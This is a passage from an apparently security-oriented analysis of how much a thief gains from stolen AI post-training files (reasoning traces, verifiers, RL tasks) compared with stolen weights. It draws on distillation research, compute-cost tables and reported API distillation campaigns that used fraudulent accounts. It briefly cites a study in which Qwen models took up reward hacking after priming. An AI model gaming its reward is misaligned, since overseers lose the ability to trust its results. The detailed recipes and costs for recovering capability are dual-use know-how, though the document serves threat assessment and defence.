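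Larger training sets still helped. The 32B model trained on the small sets scored about 15 points below DeepSeek's distilled version on AIME 2024. The ranking reversed on the first part of AIME 2025, where a later version of s1, trained on R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions, scored 60.0 against 46.1 for DeepSeek's version. The original s1 had scored 26.7, but that part of the contest has only 15 problems, so the later version's gain over the original amounts to five more correct answers.

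### Choosing teachers, questions and filters

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes a good dataset of reasoning traces. Most trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one step of the data recipe at a time.

QwQ-32B was the best teacher overall, even though R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on another science test. Students trained on mathematics questions averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests with QwQ's traces and 64.8 with R1's. A bad choice of teacher could ruin the result, as when students trained on coding questions scored 0.5 on coding tests with traces from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, compared with 29.5 with QwQ's.

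The choice of questions also mattered a lot. The best source of coding questions gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst, and mixing the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Choosing questions that a language model rated as hard, or answered at length, added four to six points over choosing at random. The team could also make the dataset much larger without new questions by having the teacher answer each existing question 16 times.

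Checking the answers helped much less. For mathematics, the team generated 63,200 answers and tried several ways of choosing half of them. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, training on answers that a GPT model had approved gave 40.0, and training on all of them gave 41.9. The team therefore left out this step.

The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3 on 12 tests. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size averaged 42.9, although it started from a different Qwen model. Five months after R1's release, a public dataset had therefore overtaken the one DeepSeek made for its small models. An attacker who had stolen DeepSeek's traces would soon have had little advantage over someone using free data.

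Research in 2026 has tried to explain why some traces suit a student better than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reviews work on "teacher-student compatibility", which holds that good traces must be varied and informative without being too far from what the student would write. One way to estimate this is to ask how probable the student finds each trace before training. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) collects responses from several teachers and, for each question x, picks

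$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ₀ is the untrained student. It compares students trained on these responses with students trained on the least probable ones, and finds that the effect depends on the student's capacity.

Low loss on part of a teacher's reasoning trace does not always predict how accurate the student will be after training. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) ranks teachers by having each one restate a problem in its own words and measuring how well the student predicts the restatement. The same measure, applied to the first tokens of ordinary reasoning, did not correlate with the student's final accuracy.

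The traces in a stolen file usually come from only one or two teachers, which the developer chose to suit its own model and which may not be the best ones for the attacker's. But the attacker could keep the questions and have an open model answer them again, so a developer's carefully chosen prompts would be worth stealing even without the traces.

### Structure and correctness

To test what student models learn from a trace, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from an early version of QwQ, damaged them in different ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged set. The model averaged 56.7 on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3 after training on the original traces. The last column below gives the share of that 9.6-point gain that each damaged set still produced.

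| What the student trained on | Average score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1 | 67% |
| Traces without words such as "wait" and "but" | 63.0 | 66% |
| Traces with 70% of digits made random | 62.0 | 55% |
| Traces with a third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| Traces with all the steps shuffled | 56.1 | −6% |
| Final solutions only, with all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 | −75% |

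Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than its content. The student has to see the reasoning in an order that makes sense, including wrong turns and how the teacher corrected them. Errors in the arithmetic matter less, unless there are too many. When the team made every digit random, the average score fell to 2.7.

They somewhat overstate their case that the content of the traces matters little. They describe the loss from training on wrong answers as only 3.2 points, but that is a third of what the student gained from training. The tests are also small. On AIME 2024, the gap between training on correct and wrong traces is three problems.

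In practice, few developers would train on wrong answers alone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems, including the wrong ones (about 15 per cent), and still found that distillation could beat RL. A thief could therefore make good use of a file that the developer had not yet checked, so it would be a mistake to guard only the final, filtered version.

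### Why developers hide raw traces

The last row of the table helps explain why many companies no longer let customers see a model's full reasoning. A student model trained on finished solutions, even detailed ones, did worse than before training. According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), OpenAI treats the raw trace as something to monitor rather than show to users, Google's Gemini provides summaries of its thoughts, and Anthropic's Claude gives a controlled view of its reasoning.

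*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* also provides the best recent figures on how much these measures withhold. It compares the average results of students trained on different versions of a teacher's output. On a scale where training on the raw internal traces scores 100, training on summaries scores about 77 and training on answers alone about 46. Summaries therefore offer real protection, but a competitor can still learn a good deal from them. Training on traces that the researchers obtained from outside the model scored 96.7, so hiding the raw text helps only while outsiders have no other way to get something close to it.

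In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, known as the "Stolen Thoughts" paper, reported that outsiders could obtain hidden reasoning from proprietary models and warned that the reasoning can include users' data and other secrets.

Hiding the trace prevents honest customers from following the reasoning or checking it for mistakes. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, propose a compromise. Their method removes the passages in which the model talks to itself and reorders the intermediate conclusions, but keeps most of the information. Student models of several sizes learned less from the rewritten traces, which fits Li and colleagues' results on shuffled steps.

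None of these defences protects the developer's own storage. The developer needs the raw traces to train its next model and to look for problems in the current one, so it keeps them even if no customer ever sees them.

### Stored traces against outputs collected through an API

An attacker who can't get into a developer's storage can still collect a model's outputs as a customer, through its application programming interface (API). In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described large-scale attempts to do this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises their disclosures. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around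 its access restrictions.

According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted different things. MiniMax, which was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, concentrated on coding agents and tool use. Moonshot focused on tool use and how agents reason. DeepSeek collected reasoning but also had Claude grade responses, in effect using it as a reward model.

Sixteen million exchanges is about 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's file for R1, but the two are hard to compare because an agent can need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. At 50 exchanges per session, MiniMax's 13 million would be 260,000 sessions. Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily tell how much a campaign like this improved the resulting models.

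An attacker who stole a developer's stored reasoning traces would get the raw reasoning, whereas a customer might get only a summary. The stolen files could also include traces from unreleased models. The thief would need to copy them only once, whereas someone collecting outputs through Anthropic's API risks being banned, because Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic and bans the accounts it finds. However, other accounts have replaced banned ones within hours.

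Storage may also hold the failed attempts. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of four, a filtered file keeps only the success. An attacker with all four attempts could pair the right answer with the wrong ones for preference training, as Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter did with the responses they saved from RL. Failures are especially useful for training agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that keeping only clean successes can remove the moments when an agent notices a mistake and fixes it.

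A customer could also collect some failed attempts, but would have to work out which ones had failed. The developer's files may already mark every attempt as right or wrong. Those labels would add little to SFT if Guha and colleagues' results hold for other models. They would be more useful for training a reward model or for finding tasks of the right difficulty, since they show how often the developer's model solved each task.

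Stored agent sessions would also let an attacker learn from environments without running them. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), each turn of a session records the agent's analysis, its plan, its commands and the computer's output. An API customer has to supply the tasks and the simulated computer to get such a record. An attacker who stole the sessions would get both sides of the exchange, including responses from private tools that the developer may have spent months building.

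One advantage of the API over the stolen file is that a customer can send the student's work to the teacher and ask for a correction or a grade. The stored sessions cover only the situations that the developer's agent got into, and a weaker agent will make different mistakes and get into situations that aren't in the file. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* describes research shifting away from collecting more sessions and towards having the teacher comment on what the student itself does. A thief with only the file would need another model to give this feedback, and the best one available might be an open model weaker than the teacher that wrote the traces.

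## What a weaker base model can take up

A developer makes these files for its own base model, but an attacker would use them on a different, weaker one. Open releases are the closest thing to a test of how well that works, because anyone can download the complete post-training files and try them on another model.

### One recipe on several base models

The best-documented case, now a few years old, began with *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which published the data, code and settings used to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The Allen Institute for AI then applied the same recipe to its own OLMo 2 base models. The table shows scores before and after post-training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

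| Base model | Data used | GSM8K before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full Tülu 3 recipe | 56.5 → 87.6 | 66.9 → 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full Tülu 3 recipe | 80.6 → 93.5 | 79.2 → 83.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Tülu 3 recipe, adapted | 67.5 → 85.1 | 63.7 → 61.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Tülu 3 recipe, adapted | 75.1 → 87.4 | 67.5 → 68.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Tülu 3 recipe, adapted | 78.8 → 87.6 | 74.9 → 77.3 |
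| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tülu 3 SFT data only | 81.5 → 79.2 | not reported |

The "before" scores come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, whose team prompted base models and finished models differently, so a change of two or three points means little. The larger pattern is still clear. If the developer has the 70B Llama and the attacker has the 8B, the recipe recovers 84 per cent of the gap on GSM8K but only 8 per cent on MMLU. For OLMo 2, the 7B model recovers 88 per cent of the gap to the 32B model on GSM8K and minus 18 per cent on MMLU.

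GSM8K makes the small models look closer in ability to the large ones than they are, because the large ones have little room left to improve on it. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the finished Tülu models scored 43.7 at 8 billion parameters, 63.0 at 70 billion and 67.3 at 405 billion.

A base model's pretraining matters as well as its size. Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on the same SFT data. Llama 3.1 8B reached 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 49.4, although the two are about the same size. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had seen much more mathematics in pretraining, reached 56.4, beating the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 53.7. An attacker who wanted one skill would do well to choose a base model strong in that subject, even a small one.

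The OLMo team reused most of the old SFT data but built new preference data. They found the multilingual SFT data worth keeping even though OLMo 2 is not meant for multilingual tasks, because removing it lowered the average score by about half a point. The new preference data had separate sets for the 7B and 13B models, each including responses from that model's own development versions. The 7B model needed an SFT learning rate four times the one that had worked for Llama 3.1 8B. After its first round of reinforcement learning (RL), the 13B model was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version, so the team ran two more rounds. An attacker would probably have to make similar changes, with less experience of the recipe.

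Later open releases are harder to use as experiments because their developers changed the base model and the post-training data at the same time. Some developers also withhold part of the data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) says that NVIDIA released a good amount of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

### Which skills come with the data

The Tülu results can also be used to imitate a theft more closely. Suppose the attacker has the 8B Llama and an older public dataset, Tülu 2, while the developer has the 70B Llama and the newer Tülu 3 data. The attacker then steals the Tülu 3 SFT file. Lambert and colleagues trained all the models needed for this comparison and gave them the same tests.

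| Test | 8B, old data | 8B, new data | 70B, new data | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 70.7 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 95% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 42.3 | 72.8 | 82.1 | 77% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 66.9 | 86.2 | 92.9 | 74% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.4 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 51% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 14.0 | 31.5 | 53.7 | 44% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 23.3 | 29.3 | 48.6 | 24% |
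| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 8.9 | 12.4 | 26.3 | 20% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.8 | 62.1 | 79.4 | 2% |

The small model learned when to refuse a request almost as well as the large one did. It also learned most of what the file could teach about following instructions, but only roughly half of the mathematics and almost none of the broad knowledge. Trained on the new data, it scored higher than the 70B model trained on the old data at following instructions (72.8 to 57.7), but lower on MMLU (62.1 to 76.0).

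Chat looks like an exception, but the scores come from different stages of training. The 8B model scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, preference training and RL, above the 26.3 that the 70B model had reached with SFT alone. To reproduce the 8B result, the attacker would need the files for the later stages as well as those for SFT.

What a model learns from a file also depends on what data the file contains. When Lambert and colleagues removed the synthetic data they had written for particular skills, the 8B model's IFEval score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the mathematics data, its GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. MMLU stayed between 61.0 and 62.4 in every version, so no part of the file seems to have added much general knowledge.

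Reasoning traces show the same division on a harder test. Ettinger and colleagues compared two models built from the same Qwen 2.5 32B base, one post-trained by Alibaba and the other trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The model trained on traces scored 54.6 points higher on AIME 2024 (70.3 against 15.7) and almost 30 points higher on a programming test. It scored slightly lower on PopQA (26.7 against 28.0) and much lower on IFBench (23.8 against 36.7), so a model does not learn instruction following from traces unless the training data contains it.

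This split makes sense because a post-training file has thousands of examples of how to lay out an answer or check a calculation, and those habits carry over to new questions. A fact about an obscure town helps only with questions about that town, and the model can learn it from the file only if the file contains it. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, so it includes far more such facts than any post-training file could.

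The hardest problems seem to require both the style of a long proof and knowledge of the mathematics, and a model can imitate the style without having the knowledge. LIMO's 817 training examples, for instance, improved an older Qwen model far less than a newer one.

An attacker could repair some of the weakness in a base model before using the stolen files. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that extra training on a mix containing about 200 million tokens of mathematics raised a pretrained 7B model's score on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5 to 63.5. Another version, with 6.4 billion tokens of rewritten problems, reached 65.5 but raised MMLU only from 59.8 to 61.4. A little training at this stage can therefore add narrow skills, but not broad knowledge.

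This extra step, which developers call mid-training, also blurs what counts as a base model. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into the mid-training data for Olmo 3 to prepare it for post-training. A stolen file that worked well on such a model might help less with one that had not been trained on reasoning traces. The developer's mid-training data would then be worth stealing as well, although people do not usually count it among the post-training files.

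### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

RL with stolen verifiers and tasks depends on answers that the model finds itself. If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, a weak base model would limit the value of even the best training environments.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is so. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance is

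$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

RL can make a model much more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in a hundred attempts, which gives it a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. RL then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers the rate on the second to zero. Averaged over both problems, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

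Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with several families of models. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 during training, while pass@256 kept falling.

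A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the team read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. The results were the same on programming problems, whose tests are nearly impossible to pass by luck.

Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. The team compared six RL methods, and each trained model's pass@1 fell between 42.6 and 43.9 points short of the base model's pass@256. But DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on a stronger model's traces, beat its base model at every number of attempts. On this evidence, stolen tasks and verifiers would make the attacker's model more dependable, while stolen traces could teach it to solve new problems.

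Yue and colleagues left open whether a much larger RL run would overtake the base model. Later in 2025, NVIDIA researchers explored this question with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek's traces, so it was not a raw base model.

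Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's help with them, and then applies RL. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. So RL can be part of a process that extends a model's abilities, but here the new reasoning came from the teacher, which is probably consistent with Yue and colleagues' view.

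Easier tasks may also help a model that never solves the hard ones and so learns nothing from them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that training on problems the base model could sometimes solve helped it with harder ones it could not. Qu and colleagues had less success when they mixed easy and hard competition problems. The results may differ because of how closely the easy tasks resembled the hard ones. If so, a developer's full range of tasks, from the retired ones to the newest, would be more useful to an attacker than the hardest tasks alone.

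These results come from fairly small open models, and the runs were probably far shorter than those at frontier labs, so it would be rash to conclude that a frontier developer's RL adds no new abilities. The experiments are a closer match for an attacker with limited computing power, and they suggest that such an attacker would gain more from files with worked solutions than from files that contain only a way to check the answer.

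### Random rewards and the value of a verifier

A 2025 result makes it harder to judge how useful a verifier is. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. For that model and test, basing rewards on the right answers added only 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain from correct rewards.

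Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Even Qwen's gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model.

One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) then tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding the opposite of the right answer made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that meaningless rewards shift the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

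Shao and colleagues had a different explanation. RL software usually limits, or clips, how far one update can change a token's probability. They think that under random rewards this limit reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen's mathematics models is to reason in the style of computer code. A third group disputes both explanations because it calculated that the clipping effect is too small and also saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies are hard to compare because, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out, they used different prompts and Qwen's mathematics models are so sensitive to prompt format that even their starting scores can change a lot.

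A more recent experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), isolates the role of the starting model by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version changed more than the other. The researchers also replaced the problems with strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied the tokens. The prompt alone can apparently bring out a useful habit, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

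A good verifier is still useful, because only correct rewards worked reliably on new problems, which are the ones an attacker would care about. But a higher score on an old benchmark after training with a stolen verifier could have very little to do with the verifier. A fair estimate of how much post-training the verifier recovered would need a second run with random rewards and a test newer than the base model. Without them, the estimate would count ability the attacker already had as recovered.

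The base model's existing tendencies also affect which faults it develops in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Small models and long traces

Reasoning traces carry more than verifiers do, but some models are too small to make good use of them. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compares students trained on long traces with students trained on short ones. The measure is simply

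$$\text{Gap} = S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{short}}$$

where each S is the student's score after training on that kind of trace. A positive gap means the long traces worked better. For models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer it was often negative. The same happened with the choice of teacher, where small students often learned more from a modest teacher than from a very strong one.

The problem was worse for small base models than for small instruction-tuned models, and milder for models that specialised in mathematics. Both results suggest that the student needs some grounding before it can benefit from a long chain of reasoning. If it lacks the knowledge to follow a step, it can only copy the wording.

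A mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from strong and weaker teachers, worked better for these small models than long traces alone. This is not a serious obstacle, because an attacker with a frontier developer's traces could make the short ones with a public model. It also applies mainly to models that fit on a phone or laptop. The distilled models with 7 billion or more parameters did learn from R1's long traces, and an attacker who could afford to run a data centre would not choose a 3-billion-parameter model.

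### The open-weight starting point

An attacker would likely start with a much better model than any in these experiments. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a public closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, which scored 337 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

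These gaps are not unusual. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Llama 3.1 405B was 71. The research group Epoch AI estimates from its own index that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

Such figures probably understate the attacker's disadvantage. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model for a public test or train on it by accident. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a thief with access to a lab's storage might well find files from those models.

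A three-month lag between finished models does not imply the same lag between their base models, because the scores measure pretraining and post-training together. If Kimi trails Claude mainly because Anthropic has better post-training data, stolen files could close much of the gap. If Claude has the stronger base model, an attacker with those files would still trail in breadth of knowledge and on the hardest problems, as the 8B Llama did. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because closed developers do not publish scores for their base models.

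Many open-weight developers release only the post-trained version of a model. Ettinger and colleagues mention, for instance, that Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen3 32B. An attacker who wanted the strongest available weights might therefore have to apply the stolen files to a model that its developer had already post-trained.

A finished model has advantages as a starting point. It solves more of the developer's tasks, so RL has more successes to work with, and it can already follow a long chain of reasoning. But it has already learned many of the easy lessons in the stolen files, and imitating answers no better than its own could make it worse, as happened to the Olmo team's development model. For an attacker who starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro, most of a stolen SFT file might be redundant. The useful part would be the small fraction that covers what Moonshot's post-training missed.

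## What the final weights would give the same attacker

An attacker who stole the final weights would have the developer's finished model, so the recovered share would be 1 on every test, however weak the attacker's own base model was.

### Running the stolen model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things that a thief with the weights would still need: enough computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. An attacker who wanted to reproduce the weights would instead need the training data, the algorithms and the training compute.

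A company or a government could easily afford the hardware to run a large model, though it would be expensive for a hobbyist. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them would hold the weights, and four eight-GPU machines would leave 560 gigabytes for working memory. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 32 GPUs would cost about $46,000 a month. The weights of the 32B version of Olmo 3 would fit on a single H100.

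The weights don't include everything a customer pays for. An agent also depends on the software that connects it to its tools, which an attacker would have to write or borrow.

### The bill for the other files

Apart from a reward model, which can pick the best of several answers straight away, the other files do nothing until the attacker trains a model with them. Reasoning traces are among the cheapest to use. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so for N parameters and T tokens the time is roughly

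$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{6NT}{3600\, s\, u}$$

where s is the GPU's top speed in operations per second and u is the share of that speed that training achieves in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put the top speed of Nvidia's H800 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ and assume that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieves 15 to 35 per cent of it.

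Two passes through DeepSeek's file for R1 come to 8.6 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them, with GPUs running at 25 per cent of their top speed, would take about 1,860 GPU-hours and cost $3,700. With 64 GPUs, it would take 29 hours.

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes more compute because the model has to write its own responses. *RubricEM* (2026) reports one run that took 10,368 GPU-hours over 20 days, using rubrics and a judge model that scored 256 attempts per batch. The run ended early because machines kept failing and the cluster was needed for other work. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 17,920 GPU-hours for RL on an 8-billion-parameter model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports 100,000 GPU-hours for a single run on a model of the same size. DeepSeek's R1 project took 147,000 GPU-hours, including creating the SFT data.

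The attacker would also have to pay for trial runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they estimate, the share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The last column below divides each cost by 22.6 per cent for the lower figure and by 9.6 per cent for the higher one.

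| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost with trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT of a 32B model on a file like R1's | 1,860 | $3,700 | $16,000–39,000 |
| RL with rubrics (*RubricEM*) | 10,368 | $21,000 | $92,000–216,000 |
| RL on Qwen3-8B | 17,920 | $36,000 | $159,000–373,000 |
| Long RL run on an 8B model (Khatri and colleagues) | 100,000 | $200,000 | $0.9–2.1 million |
| DeepSeek's R1 project | 147,000 | $294,000 | $1.3–3.1 million |

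The estimates for trial runs are crude because the ratios cover all of a company's research, including pretraining experiments and models it never released. Khatri and colleagues' whole project used just over 400,000 GPU-hours, about four times as many as its longest run, which points to the lower end of the estimates. A thief could also skip some trials, because a finished dataset already reflects the results of the developer's own experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the leaders to skip experiments in the same way. MiniMax's ratio fits this expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

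GPU prices add more uncertainty. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and Khatri and colleagues used GB200s, a newer and more expensive chip. The table also leaves out salaries and fees for judge models.

Post-training a current frontier model would probably cost much more. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If post-training took a hundred times R1's compute, it would cost $29 million, or $130 million to $306 million with trial runs. The hundredfold multiple is an assumption, since closed developers seldom publish their post-training compute.

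### What more compute cannot buy

An attacker with enough money for the compute could still get a worse model than the developer did. Khatri and colleagues found that the results of a stable RL run follow a curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and R_C is the share it solves after using an amount C of compute. A is the highest share it can reach, however much compute is used. C_mid is the amount of compute that brings half of the gain from R_0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91 per cent of that gain.

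The ceiling depends on the training method as well as on the model and the tasks. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If an attacker stole excellent tasks but didn't know such a detail, their model would stop improving too early. Small trials can also mislead, because some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings in long ones. Khatri and colleagues have published this fix, but labs may well have others they keep private.

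*RSI Arena* (2026) offers more evidence that skill matters. Ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to post-train a model. The correlation between the GPU-hours an agent used and its model's progress on benchmarks was −0.01. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above two others that had each taken about 1,000. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, no agent's model beat the version that NVIDIA had post-trained. But even the least successful agent got 32 per cent of the way to NVIDIA's version, so a shortage of engineers is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

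### Deployable capability and generative advantage

In their report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". Stolen know-how, which they call algorithmic insights, instead gives a "generative advantage", because a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no new model to run, but could have made all their later models much more useful.

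This advantage depends on having the compute, data and engineers to use the method. A thief without them might still sell the method to someone who has them. The value of stolen know-how therefore varies much more from thief to thief than the value of stolen weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets and trained models from their definition of insights, so most post-training files fall between the two kinds of loss. Training environments are the most like know-how. An attacker who can't run RL can't use them, but a capable one can train successive models on them until the models solve the tasks nearly every time. Rubrics are similar, because a good description of, say, a sound diagnosis doesn't depend on which model uses it.

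The prompts in preference data and reasoning traces can be reused to train later models, but the responses soon become worse than what newer models can write.

A reward model is more like the final weights at first, because the attacker can use it immediately to improve answers, and it may contain most of a capable language model. But it fits the developer's policy best, so it may work poorly with the attacker's later models.

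The distinction also understates how useful the weights are for training later models. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student generates. An attacker with the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but a stored file of responses doesn't contain them.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares this method with RL on the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. RL raised the checkpoint's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6, while distillation raised it to 74.4 with 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth of what RL used. Distillation also increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, and RL did not. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a similar gap for a smaller Qwen model, whose score rose from 10 to above 41 in 150 updates with a teacher but reached only about 25 with RL alone.

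*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between having a teacher model's responses and having its weights. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 59.7 on four mathematics competitions.

| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's responses | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 |

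The larger student's recovered share was 44 per cent with the responses and 61 per cent with the weights. The smaller student's shares were 9 and 28 per cent. All three models came from the same family, so an attacker whose model has a different tokenizer may get worse results.

An attacker's only reason to distil the stolen model into a weaker one would be to reduce running costs. Distillation would matter more later, when the attacker has a newer base model and wants it to learn what the stolen one could do. The extra training need not take much compute. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports 56.8 GPU-hours for 100 steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. A variant in which the student writes its responses once, before training, takes less than a tenth of that.

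### The reward implied by two checkpoints

A thief with the final weights and an earlier checkpoint could also estimate what the developer had rewarded. DPO relies on an equation that expresses a reward as a ratio of two models' probabilities. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the equation in the opposite direction, to get a reward out of two existing models. For two responses to the same prompt,

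$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

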